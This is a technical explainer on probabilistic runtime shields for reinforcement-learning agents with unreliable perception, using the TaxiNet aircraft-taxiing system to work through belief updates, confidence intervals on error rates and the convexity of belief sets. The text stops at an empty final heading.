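# Runtime shields for reinforcement-learning agents with unreliable perception: checking actions against a set of beliefs

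## Background: shields, hidden states and beliefs

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway or taxiway. A camera on the right wing photographs the ground ahead. A neural network uses each picture to estimate the plane's distance from the centreline and the angle at which it points, and a controller turns these two numbers into a steering command.

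The network is often wrong. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet in more than 4,000 simulated runs with varied light, weather and starting positions. The plane found the centreline within ten seconds and stayed near it in only 55% of runs, and it left the runway in 9%. The plane's afternoon shadow caused errors, as did a crossing runway that interrupted the painted lines. When the researchers replayed the failed runs with the true position in place of the network's estimate, none of them failed. The best retrained version left the runway in only 0.6% of runs, but still failed to track the centreline in about one in six.

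A shield is a runtime component that restricts which actions an agent can take. On this aircraft it would sit between the controller and the steering. If the controller commanded the plane to roll straight on while it was at the edge of the taxiway with its nose pointing outwards, the shield would block the command and substitute a safer one. But the shield gets the plane's position from the same camera and network as the controller. If the network outputs "centred" when the plane is at the edge, a shield that treats the output as correct will allow the unsafe command.

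Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, propose a shield for this situation. It tracks every probability distribution over the plane's possible positions that fits the evidence, and allows an action only if it is safe enough under all of them. The shield builds on a few older ideas from control theory, probability and optimisation.

### Where shields come from

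Shields became popular as a safeguard for agents that learn by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a reward that scores the result, and over many rounds learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review in Communications of the ACM, explains that the agent has to try actions to learn what they do, and some of them do harm. Penalties in the reward discourage harmful actions but don't rule them out, even after training.

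A shield can intervene before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of admissible actions to choose from, while a post-shield replaces the agent's chosen action if necessary. Pre-shields are simple to add where the learning algorithm already accepts a mask of forbidden actions. The toolkit in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this approach. It computes the risk of every action in every state ahead of time, then wraps the environment so that the agent can see at every step whether each action is allowed.

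According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, shields first appeared in work on reactive systems, which are hardware and software that respond continuously to inputs. They fit within supervisory control theory, a framework from the 1980s in which a high-level controller disables some actions of a lower-level one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to learning agents and set two requirements. The shield must enforce the safety specification during and after training, and it may forbid an action only if that action could endanger safety. Nathan Fulton and André Platzer independently developed a related scheme using a theorem prover. Shields were applied mostly to computer games at first, and more recently to robots and self-driving cars.

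According to the review, a shield's guarantee holds only relative to its model of the world. A shield that keeps an agent out of states marked "collision" does not ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly, so the guarantee does not cover TaxiNet's problem.

### States, actions and transition probabilities

The usual model behind a shield is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, and a transition function T, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Models for reinforcement learning also include a reward, which a shield does not need.

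Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, turned TaxiNet into a small model of this kind by dividing the plane's position into five bands and its heading into three, which makes 15 states. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives the boundaries. The centre band extends 1.6 metres to either side of the line, the left and right bands run from there to 4.8 metres, and the far-left and far-right bands end at 8 metres. The heading is left, straight or right, with boundaries at about 12 degrees. A plane more than 8 metres off the line, or turned by more than 35 degrees, has failed.

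The actions are to go straight, steer left or steer right, and the plane always keeps rolling forward. In the model of Păsăreanu and colleagues, each action has one certain result. For example, a plane in the centre band with its nose to the right ends up in the right band if it is told to go straight. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) adds a small probability that wind or a faulty actuator turns one command into another.

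### The state-based shield

Suppose for now that the true state is visible. A state-based shield is then just a table that gives the admissible actions for each state. (Scarbro and Mangal's term is "perfect-perception shield".) One common way to fill in the table starts from a safe set C, a collection of states in which the agent should remain, and a one-step level γ between 0 and 1. The shield allows action a in state s if the next state lies in C with probability at least γ:

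Σ T(s, a, s′) ≥ γ, where the sum runs over all s′ in C.

The taxiing model is small enough to do this by hand. Under the transition rules of Păsăreanu and colleagues, each of the 15 states has at least one action that avoids failure, so all 15 can serve as C, even with γ = 1. The table forbids 14 of the 45 state-action pairs. Ten of these would turn the plane further in the direction it already points, and the other four would take a plane in one of the outermost bands off the taxiway.

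C is rarely this easy to find. The set of all non-failure states is usually too large, because it includes states from which failure is already unavoidable, such as when a car is a metre from a cliff and heading towards it at full speed. Scarbro and Mangal mainly use probabilistic controlled invariant sets. *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* (Gao, Johansson and Xie, 2019) defines a set as invariant for N steps at level ε if, from every state in it, some policy keeps the system in the set for N steps with probability at least ε.

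The algorithm for finding such a set starts with all acceptable states. It gives each a score of 1 at the final step and works backwards. An action's score is the expected score of the next state, with states outside the set scoring zero, and a state's score is the highest score among its actions. After N rounds, a state's score is the highest attainable probability of staying inside the set for N steps. The algorithm then drops every state that scores below ε. This can lower the scores of states that may lead to the dropped ones, so the algorithm repeats the calculation on the smaller set until it drops no more states. With finitely many states it always ends, but the final set may be empty.

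If C is built this way and γ is no larger than ε, the state-based shield allows at least one action in every state of C. A policy that stays inside C for N steps with probability ε must stay inside for the first step with at least that probability, so its first action passes the shield's test. This guarantee does not cover states outside C, which the system may still reach if γ is less than 1.

Reachability analysis finds C by working backwards from the failure states. It lists them, then keeps adding every state from which, whatever the agent does, the environment could push it into a state already on the list. When the list stops growing, the remaining states form C. The method assumes the worst case for wind and other disturbances, however unlikely. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) applied reachability analysis to TaxiNet,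 once with true positions and once with the network's estimates, and the network added unsafe behaviour mainly near the left and right edges of the runway. Barrier methods also produce safe sets. They look for a function that is non-negative exactly on C and a condition on actions that stops it from turning negative. The runtime part of Scarbro and Mangal's shield can use a table from any of these methods because it needs only the allowed actions for each state.

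### Absolute and relative cut-offs

A fixed γ sets the same absolute cut-off in every state. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) deliberately avoided such a cut-off. They argue that when outcomes depend on chance, there may be states where every action carries a large risk, and a useful shield should still identify the least risky one. Their shield compares each action with the safest one available. It computes each action's risk, meaning the probability of eventual failure assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards, and allows the action if δ times its risk does not exceed the lowest risk available. With δ = 0.5, an allowed action may be up to twice as risky as the safest.

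*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) compares absolute and relative cut-offs with a numerical example. If the safest action in a state avoids failure with probability 0.75, an absolute cut-off of 0.6 allows actions whose probability is at least 0.6, while a relative cut-off of 0.6 lowers the minimum to 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. If the safest action's probability were instead 0.55, the absolute shield would allow no actions, and the relative shield would allow those with at least 0.33.

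Relative shields always allow at least one action, but they cannot bound the overall risk because, as Scarbro and colleagues put it, even the safest action in a state "may be entirely unsafe". Absolute shields do give a bound, but the agent can get stuck, meaning that the shield allows no action. Scarbro and colleagues prove that if a shield rejects every action whose risk exceeds some limit r, the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, provided that the agent starts in a safe state, never gets stuck and sees the true state.

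Under that bound, the risk over a whole mission can be much higher than the limit on each action. An example in the review by Könighofer and colleagues has one action that fails with probability 0.1 and another that never fails. A shield with a limit of 0.1 allows the risky action every time, because the agent could always choose the safe action afterwards. An agent that takes the risky action four times in a row fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. This equals the theorem's bound for r = 0.1 and n = 4, so no better bound is available in general.

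Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that, in general, no shield can both keep the total risk under a limit and never interfere with a safe policy. In a simple example, chance sends the agent left or right with equal probability, each side offers a harmful and a harmless action, and the probability of harm may be at most one half. A policy that does harm on only one side, whether left or right, respects this limit. But the shield's decision depends only on the branch that the agent is on, so a shield that leaves both of these policies untouched also allows a policy that does harm on both sides, which exceeds the limit. Shields that enforce absolute safety avoid this problem because they never need to add up risk across branches.

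Most recent work uses an absolute cut-off, with a fallback for states where no action passes. In those states, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows the actions whose safety is within a margin κ of the safest. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes in its theory that a safe action is always available, and uses a similar fallback where the assumption fails. The fallback keeps the agent moving, but the cut-off no longer protects it in those states. Scarbro and colleagues would rather treat having no allowed actions as a warning that autonomous control should end. That seems right for a taxiing aircraft, which can brake and wait for a pilot, but it is much less attractive for a machine that has no safe way to stop.

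### When the state is hidden

So far the state has been visible, but in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) the agent sees only an observation o, not the true state s. A POMDP adds to the MDP a set of observations O and a perception model Z(o|s), the probability that perception outputs o when the true state is s.

For TaxiNet the outputs are the network's guesses, and Păsăreanu and colleagues measured how often each occurs by running 11,108 labelled images through the network. The network put the plane in the correct position band 62% of the time. It classified 151 of the 629 far-right images (24%) as centred, and 38% of the far-left images. These errors matter most for safety because they occur where the plane has the least room to spare.

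A single output is therefore weak evidence, but an agent has more than one to go on. It also has its earlier observations and a record of its own actions. A belief sums all of this up as a probability distribution over the possible true states, given the actions and observations so far. Each new action and observation changes the belief in three steps:

1. Predict. For each state s′, add up b(s) × T(s, a, s′) over all states s. This gives the probability y(s′) of being in s′ after the action and before the new picture.
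2. Weight. Multiply each y(s′) by Z(o|s′), the probability that this state would produce the output that actually arrived.
3. Normalise. Divide each product by the sum of all the products, so that the results add up to 1.

As an example of a belief update, suppose the plane's nose is known to point to the right and the belief puts 0.8 on the centre band and 0.2 on the right band. The plane goes straight, drifting one band to the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise staying in its band. The predicted probability of the right band is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the other two are calculated the same way. Next, the network outputs "centred". The fourth column of the table lists the error rates that Păsăreanu and colleagues measured.

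| True band | Belief before | Predicted | Z("centred" given band) | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.842 | 0.067 | 0.19 |
| Right | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.339 | 0.251 | 0.69 |
| Far right | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.240 | 0.043 | 0.12 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.361 | 1.00 |

The network outputs "centred", but the belief assigns the centre band a probability of only 19%. The output raised that probability from 8%. It is still low because the plane had very likely drifted before the camera took the picture, and the network also outputs "centred" for a third of the pictures from the right band. Ignoring the history and treating the three bands as equally likely beforehand would give the centre band a probability of 59%.

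A belief also makes the state-based shield usable again. When the nose points right, the table for the taxiing model allows "go straight" in the centre and right bands and forbids it in the far-right band. The same holds under the drift just assumed, for any γ above 0.1. The belief therefore gives a probability of 0.19 + 0.69 = 0.88 that going straight is allowed. The probability is 1 for steering left, which is allowed in all three bands, and 0 for steering right, which is allowed in none. A shield that required a probability of at least 0.9 would block "go straight" and allow "steer left".

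*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that computing policies for POMDPs is hard and sometimes undecidable. Scarbro and Mangal avoid this problem by computing the table in advance, as though the state were visible, and handling uncertainty about the state only at runtime.

### Linear programs and over-approximation

The calculation's weak point is its fourth column. The figure 0.240 is 151 divided by 629, and a different batch of images would have given a somewhat different number. If each error rate is a range instead of a single value, the update produces a set of beliefs, and the shield has to find the worst one. Scarbro and Mangal use linear programming to find it.

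A linear program is the problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum of unknowns, where every condition on the unknowns also compares a weighted sum with a fixed number. For example, suppose the plane is in the right band with probability x, in the far-right band with probability y, and otherwise in the centre. Suppose also that x + y is at most 0.6, that y is at most half of x, and that neither is negative. The middles of the two bands lie 3.2 and 6.4 metres from the centreline, so finding the plane's largest possible average distance from it means maximising 3.2x + 6.4y.

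The pairs (x, y) that satisfy the conditions form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0.6, 0) and (0.4, 0.2). A weighted sum over a triangle reaches its maximum at a corner, so we only need to compare its values at these three points, which are 0, 1.92 and 2.56. The answer is therefore 2.56 metres. With more unknowns, the triangle becomes a many-sided solid in more dimensions, but the maximum is still at a corner, and standard software can solve problems with thousands of unknowns without listing the corners.

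When the true set of possibilities is too complicated to describe, an over-approximation replaces it with a simpler set that contains all of it. The triangle fits inside the rectangle in which x runs from 0 to 0.6 and y from 0 to 0.2. The largest average over the rectangle is 3.2 × 0.6 + 6.4 × 0.2 = 3.20 metres, at the corner (0.6, 0.2). That corner breaks the original conditions because 0.6 and 0.2 add up to more than 0.6, so the true average is always smaller than 3.20 metres.

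This error can only make a check too strict. If a rule required the average distance to stay below 3.5 metres, the rectangle would be enough to prove that the plane complies. If the limit were 3 metres, the plane would still comply, but the rectangle could not prove it. Similarly, a shield built on over-approximation sometimes blocks an action that is safe enough, but enlarging the set never causes it to allow one that isn't.

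## Estimating how often perception errs

The shield needs a range for each of the network's error rates, with some assurance that the range contains the true rate. The ranges and the assurance both come from counting the network's mistakes on labelled pictures.

### Reducing a camera and network to a table

The network's output depends on the plane's position, but also on the light, the weather and the lens, and nobody has equations for all of these. Scarbro and Mangal treat the whole chain from true state to output as a black box. They describe it only with a perception model, which gives the probability Z(o|s) of each output o in each true state s, so the shield never handles an image.

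To estimate these probabilities, a builder runs the network on pictures with known true states and counts the results in a confusion matrix, which has one row per true state and one column per output. Dividing each count by its row total gives an estimate of Z(o|s). For example, the network output "centred" for 151 of the 629 pictures from the far-right band, which gives an estimate of 151/629 = 0.240.

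A single accuracy figure would be much less useful than a rate for each state, because it depends on where the plane spends its time. TaxiNet's network classifies 84% of the pictures taken in the centre band correctly. Suppose it were right half the time everywhere else. With a controller that keeps the plane in the centre band 90% of the time, its overall accuracy would be 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 81%. With a worse controller that keeps the plane there only 40% of the time, overall accuracy would be about 64%, even though the rate for each state is unchanged.

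This matters for shields because a shield changes how the plane moves, so the mix of states after installation will almost certainly differ from the mix in the data. Scarbro and Mangal give this as a reason to avoid conformal prediction, a way of attaching error bars to a network's outputs, since its standard guarantee can fail when the mix changes. Error rates measured for each state still hold when the policy changes, but not when the pictures themselves change, as they do in fog.

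Even the claim about policies may not hold when a state covers a range of positions. TaxiNet's far-right band is 3.2 metres wide. If the network errs more often near the band's outer edge, its measured error rate averages over the positions the plane occupied during data collection, and a policy that keeps to the outer edge will give a different rate. The rate is independent of the policy only if the network errs equally often throughout the band. Scarbro and Mangal's model has discrete states, so the issue does not arise in their theory, but it does when someone divides a real taxiway into bands.

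### An interval for each entry

Suppose that n pictures show state s, and that the network outputs o for k of them. If the pictures are independent draws, k behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, turns this count into a range for the coin's bias. Its upper end is the rate at which a count of k or less would have a probability of only αₛₒ/2. Its lower end is the rate at which a count of k or more would have that probability. The builder chooses αₛₒ, the acceptable chance that the interval for this entry misses the true rate. As formulas, the bounds are:

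Z⁻(o|s) = BetaInv(αₛₒ/2; k, n − k + 1)

Z⁺(o|s) = BetaInv(1 − αₛₒ/2; k + 1, n − k)

Most statistics software can compute BetaInv(q; a, b), the q-quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters a and b. For 151 out of 629 pictures and αₛₒ = 0.05, the interval runs from 0.207 to 0.275.

Two cases need separate treatment, because one of the Beta parameters would be zero:

- If the output never appeared (k = 0), the lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is 1 − (αₛₒ/2)^(1/n). The reason is that an output with true rate p stays absent from n pictures with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the upper bound is the p for which this equals αₛₒ/2.
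- If the output appeared every time (k = n), the upper bound is 1 and the lower bound is (αₛₒ/2)^(1/n).

A common alternative is the Wilson interval, which is usually narrower than the Clopper–Pearson interval. Scarbro and Mangal reject it because it can miss the true rate more often than its stated error rate allows, especially for rates near 0 or 1, which make up most of a good network's confusion matrix. For example, suppose an output has a true rate of 0.00058 and the dataset has 300 pictures. If the output appears even once, the lower end of a Wilson interval with a 5% error rate is at least 0.00059, so the interval misses the true rate. This happens in about 16% of datasets, roughly three times the stated rate. The Clopper–Pearson interval misses in about 1.3% of datasets. It never misses more often than stated, whatever the true rate and sample size, but it is wider, so the shield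 blocks more actions.

### Confidence in the whole table

The shield's guarantee requires every interval to contain its true rate. In Scarbro and Mangal's experiments, TaxiNet has 16 states and 16 outputs (presumably the 15 combinations of band and heading, plus one for failure), which makes 256 entries. To cover them all, they use the union bound, which limits the probability that at least one interval is wrong to at most the sum of their separate error probabilities. If the error rates αₛₒ add up to no more than α, all the intervals are correct with probability at least 1 − α, which is the confidence λ. It refers to the random draw of the training data, not to the plane's chances on any particular run.

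An error rate of 5% for each entry gives no joint guarantee. The rates sum to 256 × 0.05 = 12.8, so the bound gives λ ≥ −11.8, which is true of any probability. The looseness of the bound is only part of the problem. If each interval missed independently 5% of the time, the chance that none missed would be 0.95²⁵⁶, or about two in a million.

For λ = 0.95, the builder has to share the 5% among all 256 entries, which leaves about 0.0002 for each. The intervals then grow, but not in proportion:

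| Count | Interval with 5% per entry | Interval with 5% shared among 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 300 | 0 to 0.012 | 0 to 0.030 |
| 151 of 629 | 0.207 to 0.275 | 0.180 to 0.308 |

Cutting the allowed error rate by a factor of 256 makes the interval for the unseen output about 2.5 times as wide and the other interval less than twice as wide. For an unseen output, the bound depends roughly on the logarithm of the allowed error rate, divided by the number of pictures. Using about 750 pictures instead of 300 would bring the bound back down from 0.030 to 0.012.

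The union bound is loose because it allows for the worst possible relationship between the misses. Scarbro and Mangal point out that the counts in a row come from the same pictures, so a picture that adds to one output's count cannot add to another's. Misses in the same row therefore tend to be related, and when misses cluster, the chance of at least one is smaller than the sum of their individual chances. They suggest assuming independence where that is defensible, or building a joint confidence region for each row. Assuming independence would barely help at this confidence level. Each entry's share would rise from 0.000195 to 0.000200, and the bound for an unseen output would still round to 0.030. A joint region looks more promising because it can use the constraint that each row sums to 1.

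It is unclear which version the experiments used. Scarbro and Mangal give a significance level of α = 0.05, but do not specify whether it applies to each entry or to the whole table, and they report no λ. In their theory, α without a subscript is the total, which suggests that they divided 0.05 among the entries, but 5% is also the usual default for a single interval. An assessor should check their archived code before attaching 95% confidence to the results. The measured failure rates remain valid either way, because the simulations drew their perception errors from within the intervals.

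### Outputs that never appeared

An output may still be possible even if its entry in the confusion matrix is zero. The upper bound on its probability shrinks as the number of pictures grows, but it never reaches zero.

Suppose the network never output "far left" in 300 pictures from the far-right band. If the belief update used the plain estimate of 0/300, a single "far left" output would set the far-right band's probability to zero, however strongly the plane's history pointed to that band. With an upper bound of 0.030 on that error rate, some of the beliefs the shield considers still give the band a positive probability.

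That probability can be large. Suppose the history makes the right and far-right bands equally likely, and the output occurs 5% of the time in the right band and up to 3% of the time in the far-right band. The probability that the plane is in the far-right band could then be up to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.05), or about 38%. An output that is rare in every band is weak evidence of where the plane is, and a small sample adds to the uncertainty.

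### Bins that contain unlike positions

Other researchers build similar intervals for offline verification, which calculates the safety of a whole system before it runs. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) study a car that brakes automatically when it detects an obstacle. The states are distance bins, and the only outputs are "detected" and "not detected", so one interval per bin is enough. They use Clopper–Pearson intervals and split the total error rate equally among the bins.

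The Clopper–Pearson interval covers only the average detection rate in a bin. The rate usually drops with distance, so it is lower than average at the far end of a wide bin. To account for this, Cleaveland and colleagues fit a logistic regression, a smooth S-shaped curve, to all the data to estimate how the rate changes with distance. For each bin, they take the difference δ between the curve's highest and lowest values in that bin and extend the interval by δ at both ends.

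In the synthetic test, the true rate follows such a curve and passes through 50% at 35 metres. It falls from 0.62 to 0.50 between 30 and 35 metres, so δ is about 0.12 for a bin covering that range. For a bin from 30 to 40 metres, δ would have to be about 0.24.

Extending by δ is enough if the true rate varies by no more than δ within the bin, because the average must lie between the lowest and highest rates. Cleaveland and colleagues assume the rate stays within this limit. That is plausible for an object that appears to shrink smoothly with distance. It is less plausible for TaxiNet, where a crossing runway can cause the network to err at one spot, and a smooth curve could easily miss those errors.

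They also tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA, with the object detector YOLO11 and a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. The perception data came from 500 runs at a constant 6 metres per second. In another 500 runs, the braking system took control 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second, and the car crashed in 330 of them. With the widened intervals, the predicted range of safety probabilities was consistent with these crashes at every bin width. Without widening, it was consistent only for small bins, and predictions from plain estimates instead of intervals were never consistent. Because the perception data came from a different driving policy than the crashes, the test also supports the claim that rates per state carry over to a new policy, provided that the intervals allow for variation within each bin.

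The Clopper–Pearson formula counts each frame as an independent draw, but consecutive frames from the same run look much alike. The 500 data-collection runs produced 181,000 detection results, or about 360 per run, so a five-metre bin receives around nine consecutive frames from each run. If the detector tends to succeed or fail on all nine together, the interval is too narrow. Using one frame per bin from each run would be safer.

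Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, handle more than two outputs. In their running example, a network uses pictures to estimate the position of a car in a valley. They divide the car's position and velocity into a grid of 37 × 29 = 1,073 states, and the network's error into 11 bins.

Their algorithm also uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, but divides α only by the 11 outputs, not also by the number of states. By the union bound, this covers all the entries for one state, but not the whole table. Covering the table would require dividing α by up to 11,803, which at α = 0.05 would roughly double the upper bound for an unseen output. Their safety theorem assumes that the intervals cover the whole model, so anyone who relies on it should use the stricter division.

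The algorithm also computes intervals only for outputs that occurred in a given state. A program that treats a missing interval as zero rules out outputs that could still occur, so a builder should fill the gaps with the formula for k = 0. Neither Peper and colleagues nor Scarbro and Mangal widen their intervals within bins, but the shield can use any intervals, so a builder can widen them first. Widening them for 16 outputs instead of two would require estimating how each output's rate varies with position and heading.

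### Choosing the grid, the sample and the error budget

The builder controls the number of states, the number of pictures per state and the total error rate α. The table gives the upper bound for an output that never appeared.

| Pictures per state | 5% per entry | 5% shared, 16 × 16 table | 5% shared, 64 × 64 table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.048 | 0.116 | 0.148 |
| 300 | 0.012 | 0.030 | 0.039 |
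| 1,200 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.010 |

Halving the width of every position band and heading range would turn 16 states into about 64. If the builder has 4,800 pictures, each state would then get 75 instead of 300, and the bound would rise from 0.030 to 0.148. Most of the increase comes from having fewer pictures per state, since the bound would be 0.039 if each of the 64 states had 300. But the positions within each state would be more alike, so the intervals would need less widening. Cleaveland and colleagues describe the same trade-off. A builder can compare several grids on a pilot dataset, then collect fresh pictures for the final intervals so that the choice of grid does not bias them.

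Error rates are estimated separately for each state, so the pictures do not have to follow the natural mix of states. A well-steered plane spends little time near the edge, and the 629 far-right pictures for TaxiNet average only 210 for each of the three headings. With 210 pictures, the upper bound on the rate of an unseen output is 0.043. A builder can deliberately steer the plane to the edge to collect more pictures there.

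Raising the confidence level takes fewer extra pictures than making the grid finer. Lowering the total error rate from 5% to 1% raises the bound at 300 pictures from 0.030 to 0.035, and about 50 more pictures per state would bring it back to 0.030. In Scarbro and Mangal's tests, changing α also mattered less than changing the shield's threshold β.

The builder can give the entries unequal shares of α, as long as the shares are set before the builder sees the data. Suppose the ten most important entries, such as "centred" in the outermost bands, together receive half of the 5%. With 300 pictures per state, the bound for an unseen output falls from 0.030 to 0.022 for those ten and rises to 0.032 for the other 246.

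## Choosing which beliefs to guard against

When every error rate is a range, a single history leads to many possible beliefs. The shield's designer has to decide which of them to guard against.

An interval perception model represents every table Z whose entries lie within their intervals and whose rows each sum to 1. Each table under which a history is possible gives a belief for that history, computed by starting from the initial belief b₀ and applying the predict, weight and normalise steps to each action and output in turn. The exact reachable-belief set contains all of these beliefs. An ideal shield would admit an action only if its admissibility score is at least β for every belief in this set.

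### One table for the whole run, or a new one at every step

This definition keeps the same unknown table throughout the run. Scarbro and Mangal start from this fixed definition, but their shield uses a step-varying one, which lets the table change within the intervals at every step. The step-varying set contains the fixed one because it includes the case where the table never changes.

The difference can decide whether an action passes. Suppose the plane's nose points straight ahead, so going straight keeps it in its band. The plane is in the right band with probability 0.95 and in the far-right band with probability 0.05. For simplicity, the network has only two outputs, "right" and "far right". The network outputs "right" with probability 0.8 to 0.9 when the plane is in the right band and 0.3 to 0.4 when it is in the far-right band. The plane goes straight twice, and the network outputs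 "right", then "far right".

| Reading | Lowest odds of the right band | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 19 × (0.9 × 0.1)/(0.4 × 0.6) = 7.1 | 0.877 | 0.935 |
| Step-varying | 19 × (0.8 × 0.1)/(0.4 × 0.7) = 5.4 | 0.844 | 0.950 |

The starting odds are 0.95/0.05 = 19. Under the fixed reading, a right-band rate of 0.9 for "right" implies a rate of 0.1 for "far right", and the same pair must apply to both outputs. The step-varying reading allows a rate of 0.8 for the first output and 0.9 for the second, which makes both outputs as unfavourable as possible.

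Steering right is allowed in the right band, but it would take a plane in the far-right band off the taxiway. The action's score is therefore the probability that the plane is in the right band. With β = 0.85, a shield would admit the action under the fixed reading and block it under the step-varying reading.

In this example the extra caution comes entirely from the conflict between the outputs. If the network had output "right" both times, the same table would have been the worst one at both steps, and the two readings would give the same lowest probability. With conflicting outputs the gap compounds, because each further pair of "right" and "far right" multiplies the lowest odds by 0.375 under the fixed reading and by 0.286 under the step-varying one. On TaxiNet itself the average effect of the extra caution looks small, at about 0.015 of the worst-case score for Scarbro and Mangal's sampled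 beliefs.

They give two reasons for accepting this drawback. They want the guarantee to hold for any perception error within the intervals at each step, without assuming that one table applies to the whole run. The step-varying reading is also much easier to compute, because the shield can update its current set of beliefs and discard the history. Under the fixed reading, it would also have to store which tables could have produced each belief. In the example, the least favourable belief after the first output comes from rates of 0.8 and 0.4. Under the fixed reading, the next update of that belief can't use 0.9 and 0.3, but the set of beliefs alone doesn't record this restriction.

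The fixed reading fits the statistics better, since the counts in a confusion matrix estimate a single table. But it is less realistic for a taxiing aircraft, because shadows move, the plane passes crossing runways, and the error rate may depend on where the plane is within a band. The step-varying reading covers such changes as long as the rates stay within their intervals. The confidence calculation does not guarantee this, because it covers only the average rate in each state. Even so, the step-varying reading seems the better choice for an outdoor camera.

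### Static and dynamic uncertainty

*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) studies the same choice in robust POMDPs, whose probabilities are known only to lie in certain sets. It models the problem as a game in which an opponent called nature picks the probabilities to minimise the agent's reward. Nature picks once, at the start, under static uncertainty, but can pick again at every step under dynamic uncertainty.

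In their example of a delivery drone, a dented blade causes an unknown but constant drift, which calls for static uncertainty, while wind changes during the flight and calls for dynamic uncertainty. Some cases fall in between. A city might try several placements for the monitors around a no-fly zone and then settle on one, after which the chance of detection stays the same.

If the agent can see the state, the choice between static and dynamic uncertainty often makes no difference. Earlier work proved that both give the same optimal value when the probabilities for each state and action vary independently of the others. The agent then needs no memory to act optimally, so nature gains nothing by changing the probabilities it picked. When the state is hidden, the agent uses memory, and Bovy and colleagues prove that the optimal values can differ.

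In their counterexample, one unknown probability q affects the reward on two branches that the agent can tell apart by its observations. Under static uncertainty, q is the same on both branches, so the agent can hedge. By the formulas in their appendix, its best policy earns 31⅔ + 5q from one branch and 35 − 5q from the other, for a total of 66⅔ whatever q is. Under dynamic uncertainty, nature can pick a low q on the first branch and a high q on the second, so the hedge fails and the agent can guarantee at most 65½.

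The transitions are uncertain in this example, but Bovy and colleagues also show how to rewrite a model with uncertain observations as one with uncertain transitions. Of the six earlier methods they classify, four assume dynamic uncertainty and two assume static uncertainty. One of the four, published by Soroush Saghafian in 2018, defines its problem with a single unknown model but solves it as though the model could change. Scarbro and Mangal also do this, but they acknowledge the difference and explain why they chose this approach.

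### The exact set is convex

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The exact set of beliefs stays convex in the model that Scarbro and Mangal's shield uses, which has a separate interval for each state and a free choice of table at each step. Two short arguments prove this. Scarbro and Mangal write that the set "can become nonconvex after one update", and in their appendix they attribute this to the normalising step, but that is wrong for this model.

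Start with a convex set of beliefs, such as the single belief b₀. Let y(s) be the predicted probability of state s, and let w⁻(s) and w⁺(s) be the bounds on Z(o|s) for the output o that arrived, tightened where necessary so that the rest of the row can still sum to 1. The weighting step multiplies y(s) by some rate between these bounds. The possible products u(s) are therefore exactly those that satisfy

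w⁻(s) y(s) ≤ u(s) ≤ w⁺(s) y(s) for every state s.

If two prior beliefs in the set allow the products u and u′ respectively, then the average of the priors allows the average of u and u′. This is because prediction is linear, so averaging the priors averages their predictions, and the inequalities are linear too, so they still hold for the averages. The same is true of any weighted average, so the set of unnormalised beliefs is convex.

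For normalisation, let m and m′ be the sums of the entries of u and u′. The normalised beliefs are u/m and u′/m′, and a point on the line between them has the form λu/m + (1 − λ)u′/m′. This point is a multiple of the weighted average of u and u′ with weights proportional to λ/m and (1 − λ)/m′. We already know that this average is possible, and normalising it gives the point. Geometrically, normalisation moves each point along a ray from the origin until its entries sum to 1, which maps line segments to line segments.

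Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021) state the matching fact for a different problem in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*. Their monitor estimates the risk of a landing while a maintenance vehicle may cross the runway. The sensor error rates are assumed known, but the vehicle's decisions are unknown and can differ by state and by step. Their belief updates preserve convexity for the same reason. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses interval hidden Markov models, with the intervals on the transition probabilities. The argument also works for these models if each state's probabilities can vary freely at every step.

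The mistake does not make Scarbro and Mangal's shield unsafe. A convex envelope would have been a reasonable choice anyway, because the smallest value of a linear score over any set is also its smallest value over the set's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. But the mistake does affect where to look for lost accuracy. The envelope loses accuracy because its template records the set's extent in only a few directions, not because it is convex.

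### Where convexity fails

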